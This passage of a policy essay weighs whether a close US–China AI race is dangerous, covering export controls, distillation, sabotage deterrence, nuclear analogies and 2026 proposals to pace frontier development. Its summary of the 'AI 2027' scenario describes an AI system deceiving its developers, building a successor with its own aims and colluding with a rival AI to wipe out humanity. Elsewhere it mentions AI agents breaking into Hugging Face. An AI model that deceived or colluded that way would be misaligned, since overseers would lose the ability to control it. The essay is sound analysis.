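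Stopping distillation could have the same effect. In Gan's companion model, the follower gets most of its progress from the leader's discoveries and slows sharply without them. But Bessent said on 8 September, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). If he is right, a follower that relies on copying gives the leader less reason to hurry, even if the copying continues.

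Four years of controls have not pushed Chinese developers far behind. Critics say the controls even helped them by forcing companies such as DeepSeek to use chips more efficiently. But well-enforced controls have not yet been tested. According to Singh, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If DePue is right, the small gap is partly due to smuggled and rented chips, and the November rule could widen it.

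So far the controls have pushed the two countries apart by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry and adding to its distrust. They have brought little of the promised benefit, because Chinese developers are still close enough to compete. In Stafford and colleagues' model, such a follower can be more reckless than an equal if hostility is high.

### How far the separation has gone

The United States still permits some chip exports to China. Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, according to The Straits Times, and officials will also consider licences under the new rule on rented chips case by case. But this trade has almost stopped. Bessent noted that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, and on 17 November Nvidia's acting head, Colette Kress, said the company no longer intended to sell the chip to China, according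 to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026).

Models still cross the border more freely. Z.ai said its GLM-5.3 became available on Amazon's cloud service in October 2026, a month after the American agencies accused Z.ai of malicious distillation. Microsoft has sold access to DeepSeek's R1. In the other direction, Huang reports in *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code* that Chinese engineers have widely used Claude through foreign proxies, often at their employers' expense, although neither Anthropic nor Beijing permits it.

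Global Times reports other signs of contact between American and Chinese companies. Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft exhibited at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November. Qualcomm and Huawei agreed in October to license each other's patents, including some on AI. OpenAI and Alibaba both contributed projects to a foundation that develops common tools for AI agents, so the two countries don't yet have entirely separate standards. But Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has an interest in showing that American companies want to stay in China. Also, most of the American products at Wuzhen were ordinary computers and office software, which no government treats as decisive in the race.

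The term "technology cold war" fairly describes the trade in advanced chips and, increasingly, the movement of leading researchers, but not yet AI models. Models still move between the United States and China, though this exchange would also be the easiest to stop. American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open models, and a single rule could remove them from American cloud services.

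### What third countries have to choose between

Countries with large data centres must choose between Chinese customers and easy access to American chips. By January 2025, Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and much of it served Chinese companies. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts American companies there that meet reporting requirements. This puts local operators at a disadvantage to American ones in their own countries. The Commerce Department has also said it may restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion. Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing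 strict limits*).

Choosing a model is harder, because American and Chinese models carry different risks. American models are stronger, but the June order showed that Washington can cut off foreign users without warning. MacCarthy expects this to make other governments unwilling to join a boycott of Chinese models, even though the State Department has told American embassies to publicise the dangers of those models. Chinese models are cheap, but many have weak safeguards, and their online versions send data to China. Beijing may also restrict the best of them.

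Some governments avoid choosing one side for everything. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). But the country relies heavily on China for the raw materials in its chips, so it can't follow Washington in everything. A government can also download an open Chinese model and run it domestically. Neither Washington nor Beijing can then switch it off or read the data, but the government has to supply the safeguards itself and may never receive a newer version.

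## Does a close race make war between the two states more likely?

Whether the rivalry over AI could lead to war depends mainly on what each government thinks the winner would gain. A state might bomb a rival's data centre if it expected the rival's AI system to make its own nuclear weapons useless, but it would not do so just to prevent a better chatbot.

### Why a losing state might attack

In November 2024 an advisory commission of the US Congress recommended a government programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build artificial general intelligence before anyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) responded that a race to superintelligence could start a war. They assumed, as supporters of racing do, that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They then asked what a rival would do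 if it believed both.

A nuclear-armed state is hard to conquer because it can retaliate even after a surprise attack. Superintelligence would be decisive only if it removed that ability, perhaps by finding hidden submarines or shooting down every missile. If China expected the United States to have such a system soon, it would have to act before the system worked, because afterwards it would be at America's mercy. China might therefore strike American data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, gambling that the war would stay limited.

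The evidence that a government would take this gamble is weak. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the runners-up regularly turned to military conflict, but the players' own cities were not at risk.

A follower can also keep up by stealing the leader's work. If the United States can't protect its secrets, China stays close and the crash programme gains little. If it does protect them, China loses a peaceful way of keeping up and has more reason to use force. Strict security might also concentrate the project in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy in one attack.

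### A follower that still hopes to win

Katzke and Futerman describe three situations in which a state could race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. The leader might keep its project secret, but its data centres, electricity use and staff movements would probably reveal it. Or the rival might think its own chance of winning was good enough that it would not risk a war.

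Chinese developers are a few months behind the frontier, which is closest to this last situation. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that winning is worth 1 to the follower, the present balance of power 0.6 and losing 0. Suppose also that an attack on the leader's data centres has a 50 percent chance of restoring the present balance, and that the follower loses if it fails. The attack is then worth 0.3, so a follower with a 40 percent chance of winning the race will wait, because waiting is worth 0.4. If the leader pulls ahead and that chance falls to 20 percent, attacking becomes the better choice.

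A close race therefore gives the follower a reason to wait, but only while it expects to stay close. If its spies reported that the leader was about to pull far ahead, the follower might attack even while the visible gap was small.

In the example, a failed attack is no worse than losing the race. If failure meant a nuclear war worth −1, the attack would be worth −0.2, and the follower would never choose it. The danger depends on a government believing both that losing the race would be almost as bad as war and that it could keep the war small.

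Katzke and Futerman also consider a leader that pulls away slowly, so that the follower would see defeat coming and have time to intervene. But they think gradual advances would spread across borders before anyone gained a decisive lead. Since R1, Chinese developers have repeatedly caught up with earlier American models within months, which fits this view.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers on these dangers for the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, an institute at the University of Pennsylvania. In one of them, Karl Mueller suggests that China might not try to finish first. As a "fast follower", it could let the Americans do the expensive pioneering, copy the results and put them to use faster. An attack on American laboratories would then destroy the work China hoped to copy.

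In another of the papers, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe treat DeepSeek as a sign that the two countries are approaching rough parity. They expect both countries to reach each major advance at nearly the same time, with neither knowing how long a lead will last. Under those conditions, a government has less reason to try something drastic. But their paper assumes these conditions, which would no longer hold if AI began to improve itself quickly in one country.

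A close follower can also tempt the leader to attack. Mueller notes that a state that developed advanced AI first might use force to keep its advantage. A rival three months behind, unlike one several years behind, could soon erase that advantage.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, published an essay in Time, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, that opened with the release of R1. They called the release a dangerous turning point in the race and recalled how quickly the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents their proposal at greater length. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either side could destroy the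 other even after being attacked.

Under MAIM, each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to produce superintelligence. A state might begin by secretly corrupting a model or its training, then move to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb data centres or power plants. If both states expect this, neither gains by starting such a project, and both slow down without a treaty. Unlike a nuclear power, which threatens to punish an attack after it happens, a state using sabotage tries to stop its rival before the rival has gained anything.

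*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that such a system is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has the means to sabotage it. A strong second developer helps with both, because a country whose laboratories are only months behind has engineers who can recognise what the leader is building and find its weak points.

A close follower also has more to lose from retaliation. Mueller warns that a state that is losing badly might welcome the destruction of both countries' AI projects, because its rival would lose more. A follower with nearly equal models would lose almost as much as its rival. The threat of retaliatory sabotage should therefore restrain the Chinese government more than it would restrain the government of a country far behind.

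### Can anyone see the danger coming?

Critics doubt that rivals could observe each other well enough for deterrence to work, an objection made in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether the computers inside are serving customers or training a superintelligent system. Even published models are hard to judge, as CAISI's disagreement with DeepSeek over V4 Pro showed. A government judging an unpublished model could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

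Sabotage may also not work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists earlier campaigns against nuclear programmes, including Allied sabotage in Nazi Germany and American cyberattacks on Iran and North Korea. North Korea still has nuclear weapons. American AI would be harder to sabotage than a nuclear programme because many companies run it in many places. Bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere or what the engineers know, and nobody can sabotage weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

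*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI may improve surveillance and defence so much that secret sabotage becomes impossible. States could then threaten only missile attacks, and a peace that depended on those threats would be dangerously unstable.

Even a state able to attack might not convince its rival that it would. Mueller points out that a precise red line can make a threat more believable, but it also lets the rival go right up to the line, while a vaguer threat might keep it further away. AI makes this worse because it improves in many small steps, none of which looks worth a war with a nuclear power. If a state has a 70 percent chance of noticing a dangerous project in time, a 50 percent chance of then daring to act, and a 50 percent chance of succeeding if it acts, the project has an 82.5 percent chance of surviving.

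Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer such critics. They think no superpower would accept a rival turning its lead into a permanent advantage, so threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them. The right measures could make those threats stabilising. Mueller discusses one measure, deliberately leaving American data centres open to attack to reassure China. He doubts this would be easy, since private companies own the data centres. It would also expose them to every other attacker.

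Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that states will be tempted to sabotage a rival than that deterrence will be stable. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the original argument as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. That forecast could come true without deterrence working, if each government secretly sabotaged the other and neither slowed down.

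### Would superintelligence decide a war?

Every argument for attacking early assumes that the winner of the race could disarm its rival. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, thinks this is very unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb at almost the same time. No computer could rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could add decoys. Even against perfect missile defences, a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities.

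North Korea has a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads than the United States, but its few nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of destruction, and the side that cares more about the outcome can win. On this view, better AI makes a state stronger, but conflict between nuclear powers still depends on how much risk each side will accept.

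A close second strengthens Fearon's argument. He notes that a brilliant weapon design still needs factories, training and thousands of decisions before an army can use it. A state three or four months ahead would have little time for any of this before its rival had similar AI.

Nobody knows what a superintelligent system could do, which weakens Fearon's case. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that a threat can be real even if it is hard to imagine, as viruses were before modern medicine. A mistaken belief in such a threat could also be enough to cause an attack. Dario Amodei has written that democracies should use AI for "robust military superiority", and a Chinese official might take him literally. Mueller therefore advises a leading country not to exaggerate what its AI will do for its armed forces.

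In an October paper, Rendall and colleagues warn that in a race the United States might lose, war might break out, or people might lose control of AI. They see reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war, as well as reasons to fear it. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, as Trump seemed to when he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. It is also hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But that reluctance might disappear if one country's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly.

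They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all, since neither its public statements nor its behaviour clearly indicate that it is. If they are right, Beijing has less reason to attack than Katzke and Futerman's argument implies, though American talk of a race could persuade it to join one.

Two evenly matched states could also go to war through miscalculation, because each thinks it would win. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, and Rendall and colleagues note that a secret cyberattack could leave one side weaker than it knows. This risk is greater in a close race, where a small error changes who seems to be ahead.

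Sarah Kreps thinks uncertainty is the main danger, so fast, visible progress towards advanced AI would be safer than a long period of guessing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, fears speed itself. He describes a "flash war", in which automated weapons react to one another before people can intervene. Trump and Xi's vague agreement to keep people involved in military decisions addresses this danger only in principle. The two views differ less than they seem to, because Kreps's argument depends on each side being able to follow the other's progress. Fast progress in secret would bring both uncertainty and the risk of a flash war.

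If the two states go to war, the most likely cause may be their older dispute over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in fighting. Mueller adds that once a war began, for whatever reason, each side might attack the other's AI industry. Export controls may have weakened one of China's reasons to avoid war, because it has less to lose from damage to Taiwan's factories if it can't buy their best chips.

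### What the end of the nuclear monopoly did

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. Kreps describes 1945 to 1962 as a time of deep uncertainty, with repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. These crises don't show that either a monopoly or a close contest kept the peace. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had a bomb. The Korean War began less than a year after the first Soviet test. When the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962, it had many nuclear weapons but was still far behind the United States in long-range missiles.

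The Cuban missile crisis resembles the AI problem most closely, because the Soviet Union was trying to close a gap quickly and the United States, which was ahead, threatened force. According to Rendall and colleagues, the United States risked nuclear war because it would not accept a rival gaining a decisive advantage. A follower's sudden advance can therefore be as dangerous as a leader's. The United States did not always react this way, however. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that it considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

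There were too few crises to separate the effect of the nuclear gap from the effects of everything else that divided the two sides. Berlin and Korea, for example, would probably have caused conflict even without nuclear weapons.

The effect of a strong second power on arms control is somewhat clearer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put an international body in control of all dangerous nuclear work. One, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

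This supports the view that a strong second developer makes agreement easier, since a state has little reason to sign a treaty that keeps it weak. But the treaty came 19 years after the first Soviet test, and the two governments set up a hotline only after the Cuban crisis showed how much they needed one. The treaty also restrained other countries more than the superpowers, whose combined arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s.

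Under a similar bargain over AI, the United States and China would keep the most dangerous models away from everyone else. Chinese developers would then have to stop publishing the weights of such models, even though several of these developers win customers by publishing weights.

The United States also shared some safety technology with the Soviet Union, telling it about permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Hatz reports research by Jeffrey Ding suggesting that sharing safety technology requires more trust as the technology becomes more complex, because each side has to reveal more of its secrets. Locks for AI would probably be among the harder technologies to share.

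### Do rising powers cause wars?

A broader theory predicts a danger of war whenever a challenger approaches the strongest state. The political scientist Graham Allison calls this the "Thucydides trap", after the Greek historian who blamed a war on the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. According to He and Heeks in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, Allison studied past rivalries and concluded that war between the United States and China was much more likely than people recognised.

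Steve Chan and Richard Hanania found flaws in how Allison chose his cases. The choice matters because a list of famous rivalries will include many that are famous for ending in war. Chan also questioned the assumption that a rising power wants to overturn the existing order, and pointed out that third countries often influence whether a war begins. Kai He argued that international institutions can help power pass peacefully from one state to another.

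The idea of preventive war is narrower and has better support. Rendall and colleagues, citing the political scientist Dale Copeland, write that states have started wars because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. This does not mean that most such fears led to war.

Neither theory fits DeepSeek very well. Chinese developers have mostly stayed a few months behind since January 2025, so China is not steadily overtaking the United States in AI models. A country could also have the best model but the weaker navy or the smaller economy. China's rise as a whole might frighten Washington, but DeepSeek is a small part of it.

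### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Parity in nuclear weapons became fairly stable because each side could destroy the other even after being attacked, so a few more warheads changed little. Equally good AI gives two countries no such guarantee. If one country's AI starts to improve itself faster, the other isn't protected by having been level a month earlier. Their existing nuclear weapons protect both countries now, and will continue to do so only if Fearon is right that AI can't defeat those weapons.

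A nuclear test is also a clear event that other countries can detect, while no single event would prove that a laboratory had built superintelligence. Private companies develop most AI, and the same model can write software for a bank or help plan an attack. Inspectors can count missiles, which have one purpose, but they can't treat AI models the same way.

AI also moves much faster. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, whereas by Raschka's method R1 was 130 days behind at its release. In a paper by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage notes that the superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to build contacts between their militaries. In AI, the balance could change within weeks or months, leaving governments much less time to learn what would provoke the other side.

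## Would a wider American lead be safer than a close second?

A lead of years rather than months would give governments and developers more time to notice dangers and agree on rules, but they might not use that time. The best-known advocate of a wider American lead is Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, would benefit from one.

### The lead as time for safety

About a week after R1's release, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that he expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. He expected American companies to have those chips, and he described two possible worlds, depending on whether China could get them too.

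If China could get the chips, the world would be "bipolar", with very powerful AI in both the United States and China. Amodei doubted that the two would stay balanced, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and already had a larger industrial base. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time. AI can help build better AI, so the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei wanted to prevent Chinese military dominance, but he did not want to deny China new medicines or economic growth.

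In an interview with ChinaTalk in February 2025, Amodei argued that if the United States and China were evenly matched at every stage, both would keep going because AI has so much economic and military value. A country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months of its lead on making its systems safe and still be first. It could gain such a lead by developing faster, but that would leave less time to be careful. Amodei therefore preferred to slow China with export controls.

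Nearly two years later, the United States is far ahead in chips but only slightly ahead in models. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. China's smaller supply of chips has not been enough to produce a unipolar world.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) attributes China's small gap with the United States in AI to smuggled chips, rented data centres and distillation. It describes two possible futures, depending on whether Washington stops these practices.

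In one scenario, Washington succeeds. Chinese developers run short of computing power, and American models have a growing lead of 12 to 24 months. When an American laboratory releases a model with a major new ability in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set the rules for AI, and their advantage gives them leverage to win Beijing's cooperation.

In the other scenario, Washington does too little and Chinese models stay a few months behind. China makes up for its weaker models by adopting them faster in its economy, army and hacking operations, and by selling cheap versions abroad. Anthropic expects close competition to push companies in both countries to release models sooner with less testing, and to make governments reluctant to pass safety rules.

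Both futures depend on the assumption that computing power determines who has the best models once copying stops. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's chips would supply 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

A wider American lead improves safety only if a leader with plenty of time takes more care. Anthropic's favourable scenario does not show this happening. In that scenario, American laboratories keep releasing much stronger models and their lead keeps growing, whereas a leader that used its lead to work on safety would see it shrink. Anthropic also describes the competition as an ongoing contest with no finish line. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader far ahead in that kind of contest prefers to keep racing.

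By December 2026 the measured gap looked more like the unfavourable scenario, but developers still took some precautions. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and Anthropic postponed training its next model in November. That summer's accidents probably influenced these decisions more than the size of the gap did.

### "AI 2027" and its two endings

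In *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, the AI Futures Project imagines a much faster race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese follower, DeepCent. China gathers its researchers and chips into one national project and steals the weights of an OpenBrain model. By the autumn of 2027, DeepCent is about two months behind. AI does most of OpenBrain's research, and the company's staff find signs that their newest system is deceiving them. An employee leaks a memo about these signs, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using the system.

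In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because it fears losing its two-month lead. The system designs a successor that serves the system's own aims. This successor makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and AI eventually wipes out humanity.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the system, brings in outside researchers and has OpenBrain build models whose reasoning people can read. These steps use up part of the American lead. The American government responds by transferring most of the computing power of the country's other leading AI companies to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's supply from 20 to 50 percent. OpenBrain then builds superintelligent AI that obeys people. DeepCent never slows down, and its AI betrays its makers in a deal with the American system.

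The gap is the same in both endings of AI 2027 until the committee decides, so a close follower does not make disaster inevitable in that scenario. Keeping a two-month lead seems worth a terrible risk because AI is speeding up its own development. The slowdown works because a few months of careful research are enough to make superintelligent AI safe. If that research took two years, OpenBrain would lose its lead long before finishing it.

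Plan A, the AI Futures Project's later proposal for a joint pause, avoids this problem because China would pause when the United States did, so neither country would fall behind by doing safety work. It depends instead on inspectors finding any secret programme in time.

### The calls of 2026 to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

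In September, Amodei (2026) took up their phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He pointed to the agents that had broken into Hugging Face and feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could now greatly reduce the risk. Slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

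His plan had three steps:

- Every leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with government help where the law now prevents such agreements.
- Democracies would try to coordinate with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* lists four levels of ambition for this step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

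The slowdown was not to let China overtake the United States, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would slow the use of AI to build AI by making a company with a much more capable new model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. The law would also block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match.

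Amodei still opposed a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called the delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

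On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different proposal, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. To measure ability, OpenAI would rely mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. For example, a model that always gave the correct next word fragment a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4.

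A limit of this kind could shrink the lead more than a fixed wait would. If safety work took six months to meet the standard, a follower three months behind would have time to reach the same limit. The leader would then keep its place only if the follower stopped there too. OpenAI wants every frontier laboratory to accept shared standards, but its proposal does not mention China.

### How much of a lead a wait would use

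The simplest calculation assumes that the leader makes no progress during a delay while the follower continues at full speed.

| American lead | Used by a six-week delay | Used by a 60-day wait | Used by a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 66% | 99% |
| 4 months | 34% | 49% | 74% |
| 6 months | 23% | 33% | 49% |
| 7 months | 20% | 28% | 42% |
| 12 months | 12% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 months | 6% | 8% | 12% |

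The proposed wait would therefore use up most or all of a three-month lead, which is roughly the current gap in general ability on public tests. It would use up less than half of a six- or seven-month lead, the gap Epoch AI found in cybersecurity.

In 2025 Amodei suggested using six months of a two-year lead, or a quarter of it. A quarter of a three-month lead is about three weeks, and a quarter of a 12-month lead is three months. Two years is the top of Anthropic's range for the lead in 2028, and even then six months would be well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. To gain that much time and stay comfortably ahead, the United States would also need China to slow down, by agreement or because of controls.

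The wait would recur each time a company built a much stronger model. With two such models a year, the waits could total four to six months, longer than today's lead.

These figures overstate the lost time, however, because a company could continue its research with older models while it waited. If the new model made research 1.5 times as fast, the company would get as much done in 90 days without it as in 60 days with it, and would lose 30 days. If the new model made research three times as fast, the company would lose 60 days. It would therefore lose the most time when AI was accelerating its own development, which is also when Amodei thinks the wait is most necessary.

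Unreleased models also affect estimates of the American lead. ChinaTalk's article on a slowdown starts with an average gap of about seven months between public models, then adds two months because American laboratories often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. If the lead is nine months, a 90-day wait would use a third of it.

Copying also matters because a follower that learns from the leader slows down when the leader does. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist rides close behind another to save effort. Drafting includes distillation, buying training material cheaply once it is no longer new, and learning which research ideas have worked. The Institute for Progress estimates that America's advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets China recover about half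 of it.

If the follower advanced at half speed once the leader stopped, as in Gan's companion paper, a 90-day halt would shorten the lead by about 45 days instead of 90.

American companies are trying to prevent this copying. Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning and blocks suspicious requests, and its early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90 to 99 percent less data as a result. Distillers can still learn from the models' code and actions. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow, but Chinese progress would also depend less on American progress. A later American slowdown would then shrink the lead faster.

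A laboratory that delays a model's release, but not its use in research, keeps building in the meantime. Suppose that Chinese models are seven months behind public American models and nine months behind unreleased ones, and that American companies then hold every model back for another six months. Chinese developers who only copied public models would stay seven months behind those models and fall 15 months behind the unreleased ones. If they did not copy at all, they would come within one month of the public models but would still be nine months behind the unreleased ones. China would then seem to be catching up, although the true gap had not changed.

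Limits on American computing power would shorten the country's lead, though perhaps by less than people expect. If 16 times as much computing power puts a developer 13 months ahead, each halving of the American supply would shorten the lead by a little over three months. That would still be serious if the true lead were only three or four months.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without losing its lead more easily than many people think, and so might regulate its own companies without waiting for an agreement with China. The evidence for this is much stronger for longer testing before release than for a halt of a year or more, because Chinese developers have their own researchers and would continue without American models to copy.

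### Would the leader use its lead to slow down?

A long lead gives companies time for safety work, but they may use it to go faster. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Anthropic was then at or near the front of the field and had been warning about the dangers for years.

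Amodei accepts part of this objection. He wants a "race to the top", where companies compete to be safer. He writes that a leading company has more influence on the others, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that others then copy Anthropic's speed as well as its precautions. He believes those precautions are inadequate, so he considers this a bad trade. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can encourage safer practices without being in first place.

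American companies would still race each other if the United States had a wider lead over China. In his 2025 interview, Amodei said that a single law can bind all American companies, but that no such law can bind both the United States and China. A wider lead would make a law on American companies easier to defend, because fear of China would be a weaker argument against it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in many of the policies it advocates. Tighter export controls would hold back competitors that sell similar models for less, and a ban on distillation would protect its research spending. Amodei published his September essay while the company was preparing a public share sale, which raised $81 billion in November. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day he announced the training delay, though other news may have contributed.

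Because of this interest, Anthropic's claim that a large American lead would make everyone safer deserves more scrutiny than the same claim from a group with nothing to sell, but the interest does not make the claim wrong. Some of the proposals would cost Anthropic money, including the wait, the outside evaluators and the power to block its models. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, supports the main proposals on export controls.

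### The danger of a single dominant power

A lead large enough to remove the fear of China might also remove an important limit on American power. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could replace those people. A president or company head in a democracy who wanted to keep power illegally would also need people's help, and an obedient AI system might follow unlawful orders that soldiers and officials can refuse.

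In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people keep control of AI, but a small committee decides what the most powerful systems do, and its Chinese rival can no longer restrain it. This happens partly because the US government takes computing power from other American companies to stay ahead. A wider lead that depends on merging the leading laboratories would thus reduce the risk of losing control of AI by increasing the risk that a few people hold too much power.

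OpenAI prefers that many companies succeed, partly because competition keeps power from concentrating. Competition among American companies would protect Americans from any single company, but it would do less to protect other countries from the American government, which could direct all of those companies at once. A strong Chinese developer gives other countries another supplier and may make that government more careful about how it treats them.

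Supporters of an American lead reply that courts, elections and a free press restrain the United States but not China. Anthropic cites the surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang, where the Chinese state already uses facial recognition and biometric data. The reply is strong as a comparison of the two governments today but weaker as a forecast, because a government with a permanent advantage in AI would have new ways to escape those restraints. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important* calls an American AI dystopia preferable to a Chinese one but denies that these are the only choices.

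### How a bid for a lead looks from Beijing

Trying to gain a lead can make the other side hurry. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay paired American caution with tighter limits on China's access to chips and to data centres abroad. In an editorial, Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook" and said that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*.

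That same weekend, Trump gave Beijing more reason for suspicion by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If China believes that, it cannot accept being permanently second. Its government might put more money into chips, refuse inspections or, in the worst case, consider an attack before the American lead became decisive.

The New Indian Express makes a related objection using the model of Roussel and colleagues. Amodei asks the United States to both slow down and widen its lead, which matches the case where a leader pauses while a follower races to overtake it. The newspaper argues that in this model the follower stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips, so sharing evidence about accidents would do more to slow China than export controls would. This is a fair point about China's willingness to race, but the controls are meant to reduce its ability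 to race, and they could work even if its willingness stayed the same.

A speed limit that included China would also be hard to check, because satellites can't show what a data centre is computing. Evaluators inside American laboratories could confirm that the companies were observing a 60-day wait, but China has not agreed to let anyone do the same in its laboratories.

Amodei still thinks cooperation is worth trying. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that agreements might make AI about 10 percent safer, and that much more could be possible with truly convincing evidence that AI endangers every country. Anthropic expects China to cooperate most when the American lead is large. But the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when only the United States had the bomb, which suggests the opposite.

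### Would a Chinese victory be much worse?

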